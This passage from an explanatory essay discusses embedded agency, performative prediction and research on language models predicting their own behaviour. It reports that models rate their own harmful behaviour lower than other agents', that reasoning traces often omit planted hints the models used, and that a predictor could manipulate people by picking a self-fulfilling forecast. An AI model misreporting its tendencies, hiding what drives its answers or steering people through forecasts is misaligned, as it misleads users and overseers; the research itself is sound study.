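which has no value. Another reader suggested that an agent could never be certain of its own program, and so would never be quite certain of its action either. The posts reply that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. Their example is a machine that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

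Suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a sound machine and −100 to a damaged one. The machine reasons that if it goes right, it must be damaged, so going right is worth −100. A sound machine therefore always goes left, which is why only a damaged machine goes right. If the machine instead calculates the value of *setting* its path to the right, with a one-in-a-million chance of damage, it gets almost 10.

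A machine that relies on conditioning here mistakes a sign of damage for a cause, like the people who tried to prevent cancer with mints. Ismael can avoid this mistake because she agrees with Price that agents should treat their actions as interventions. That still leaves open how a machine could learn the value of an action it never takes. Shrapnel and colleagues' machine learns by acting and comparing the results with its predictions, so it would learn nothing about the right-hand path.

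Designers often make a learning machine choose at random now and then, at moments it can't foresee. *Embedded Agency* describes a case in which this misleads the machine. A machine applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. If it steals only when its random process selects stealing, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. The machine therefore learns that stealing is profitable, but the interviewer would never hire it if stealing were its policy. The value of an act can depend on how the agent comes to do it, and the advice to treat the act as a free variable gives the agent no way to allow for this.

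People rarely have such trouble. Someone who is sure of taking the ten may imagine taking the five and think "I'd have to be blind!", but they still take the ten. The posts conclude that human decision-making does something nobody yet knows how to state as a formal rule. The problem looks easy on paper because whoever states it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, but the agent has to make that separation from inside the world.

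### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, have developed a mathematical theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis such an agent considers is about what they call a universe, which includes the agent as well as its surroundings. From everything that has happened so far, the agent derives two kinds of prediction:

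P(next action | history), its self-model

P(next observation | history, next action), its model of the environment

To choose the best course of action, the agent ignores the self-model and uses only the model of the environment. It predicts what it would observe after each possible action and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. This is very close to Ismael's free variable, although Meulemans and colleagues arrived at it from the theory of machine learning. They have to assume that the agent gives every possible action a nonzero probability, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". Without this assumption, the second prediction would be undefined, like 0/0. The assumption ensures that every action has a value, but that value may not be sensible, as the example of the machine on the left-hand path shows.

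If one of the agent's hypotheses matches the universe it is in, the agent's self-model gradually comes to match its behaviour. The agent can then predict its own choices almost perfectly and still make them without consulting the prediction. This supports Hieronymi's view that people can be certain of a choice and still have to make it.

Meulemans and colleagues also describe a simpler agent that does use its self-model. It treats only its present action as open and relies on the self-model to forecast what it will do afterwards. A person does much the same when she allows for her weak will in choosing an exercise plan.

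Unlike Ismael, they let the agent treat its own action as evidence. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its action as evidence expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. An agent that treats its action as an intervention holds fixed the probability *q* that the copy will cooperate:

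Cooperate: 3*q*

Defect: 5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*

Defecting is better whatever *q* is, so two such agents both defect and get 1 each.

On Ismael's view that agents treat their actions as interventions, the agent should apparently defect. She could reply that two copies running the same program make a single decision, and that the intervention should cover both copies, but then she would need a rule for how similar two machines must be to count as one decision-maker. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential method partly because it allows such cooperation, and partly for the practical reason that today's large AI models estimate what usually follows what and don't easily allow for interventions.

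Meulemans and colleagues remark that their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. If every hypothesis describes a deterministic universe, each one already specifies what the agent will do and how much reward it will get. Choosing an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else, so the agent picks the action that leaves the universes with the most reward. The choice doesn't change anything in the actual universe, just as choosing doesn't change the past on Hoefer's account.

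The agents in this theory are idealised. The most general version considers every universe a computer could simulate, which no real machine could do.

### Several accurate answers

Many AI systems predict things they also influence, and their designers often train them for accuracy alone. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt developed a general mathematical framework for this situation, which they called performative prediction. For example, a bank's model of who will repay a loan affects what applicants report about themselves, and therefore the data the bank uses to train its next model.

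The theory distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. Let *L*(*m*, *n*) be the average error that model *m* would make on the data that arise when model *n* is in use. Then a model *n* is

stable if *L*(*n*, *n*) ≤ *L*(*m*, *n*) for every model *m*

optimal if *L*(*n*, *n*) ≤ *L*(*m*, *m*) for every model *m*

A stable model, like a stable prediction, stays the same when it is retrained on the data it has produced. An optimal model has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data it would produce.

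Suppose a machine publishes the probability *p* that a bank will fail, and the bank's customers react so that the actual probability becomes 3*p*² − 2*p*³. There are three stable forecasts:

| Published probability | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bank survives if the machine forecasts 0 and fails if it forecasts 1, so both forecasts are accurate. If the machine's designers keep replacing its forecast with the latest failure rate, the starting forecast decides the outcome. From 0.4, the forecasts fall to 0.352, then 0.284, and continue towards 0, while from 0.6 they rise to 0.648, then 0.716, and continue towards 1.

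The forecast of 0.5 matches the failure rate, since half of such banks do fail, but no other forecast in this example has a larger average error. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster allowed to choose at random among several predictions can always find ones that match the outcomes they influence, however people respond. He also proves that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes and may do as badly as the worst alternative.

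*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) sets out when these difficulties arise. If predictions have only a weak and smooth influence on outcomes, and the measure of error is well behaved, there is a single stable model and repeated retraining finds it. In the bank example, the probability of failure would always have to change by less than the forecast does, but around 0.5 it changes by one and a half times as much. When the influence is strong, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable even if one exists.

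There may also be no stable model. In an example that Farina and Perdomo take from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining produces the forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Outcomes also jump at cutoffs in practice. Some public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and pupils just below it are much more likely to graduate than pupils just above it.

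Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture of models always exists, from which the machine picks one at random each time. In the example that alternates, the machine could pick with equal probability between a forecast of exactly one half and one very slightly above it. Half of the outcomes would then be 1 and half would be 0, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on those data. Like the light box's stable forecast of 0.5, the mixture is right only on average.

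*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that retraining a model until it stops changing may not achieve the model's purpose. Ismael's computer could use its preferences to choose between several true answers, but a machine trained only for accuracy may have no preferences, in which case the starting point or some other accident of training determines which answer it gives. Anyone who wants the bank to survive has to build that aim into the machine or choose among the accurate forecasts themselves.

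*Embedded Agency* considers the same situation from the point of view of the person who receives the forecast. If several different predictions would each come true once you heard them, a powerful predictor can control you by choosing which one to tell you. You can protect yourself by deciding in advance how you will respond. This is a good reason to value the ability to defy forecasts, even if you seldom use it.

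### What language models predict about themselves

Language models can read forecasts of their own behaviour, so researchers could use them to test the part of Ismael's argument that the chess program can't. Researchers have mostly studied the slightly different question of whether models can predict their own behaviour.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives an example in which a model reads a prompt and must name the second character of the output it would produce. Binder and colleagues also trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the others predicted it, and the researchers concluded that it had privileged access to its own behaviour.

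Later evidence is less clear. The 2025 paper objects that Binder's models needed special training before they showed strong signs of self-knowledge, and that differences between models make the comparison hard to interpret. It compares what models report about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

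*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an earlier test by Rudolf Laine and colleagues that comes closer to involving a choice. Models including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when they had to predict which of two rules they would use in a situation that both fitted equally well, all of them did only slightly better than chance. According to the paper, models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, but the results don't show that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

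Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much larger test, with nine sets of behavioural evaluations and twelve model configurations from six laboratories. One evaluation measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each school or university subject. The model also predicts these rates. Blandfort and Pawar score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship. These are averages over all the evaluations:

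| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
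| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models (0.27 against 0.25). Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at telling which tendencies were their own. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of what it would do is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave.

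These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's assurance that it would never do something harmful. They count neither for nor against Ismael's account, because her argument is about what happens when a system receives a forecast before it acts. Binder and colleagues asked models about hypothetical prompts, and Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions with behaviour they measured separately. Neither study gave a model its own forecast and then had it decide what to do. A system could also predict itself very badly and still choose by comparing options, as many people do.

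One part of the study comes close to interference. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to pressure 30 per cent of the time and learns to report this figure, but the training lowers the rate to 20 per cent, so the report is no longer accurate. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and another round of training might bring the two figures together or move the behaviour again. Training on almost anything can change a model's behaviour as a side effect, so the change doesn't show that the models used the forecast as a reason to behave differently.

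Researchers could test Ismael's claim directly by putting the forecast in the prompt. They could tell a model that it will give in to the user, tell it in otherwise identical conversations that it will stand firm, and compare what it does. If it behaved the same way both times, it would be ignoring the forecast, as the chess program does. If it did the opposite of the forecast each time, it would be acting like the light box. The researchers could also vary the model's instructions to find out whether it treats the forecast as one consideration among others.

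Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model may produce a forecast of its own action and then read it while deciding. But the written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what determines the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Similarly, people in experiments from the 1970s confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. To find out whether a forecast in a model's reasoning affects its action, researchers would have to change the forecast, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes.
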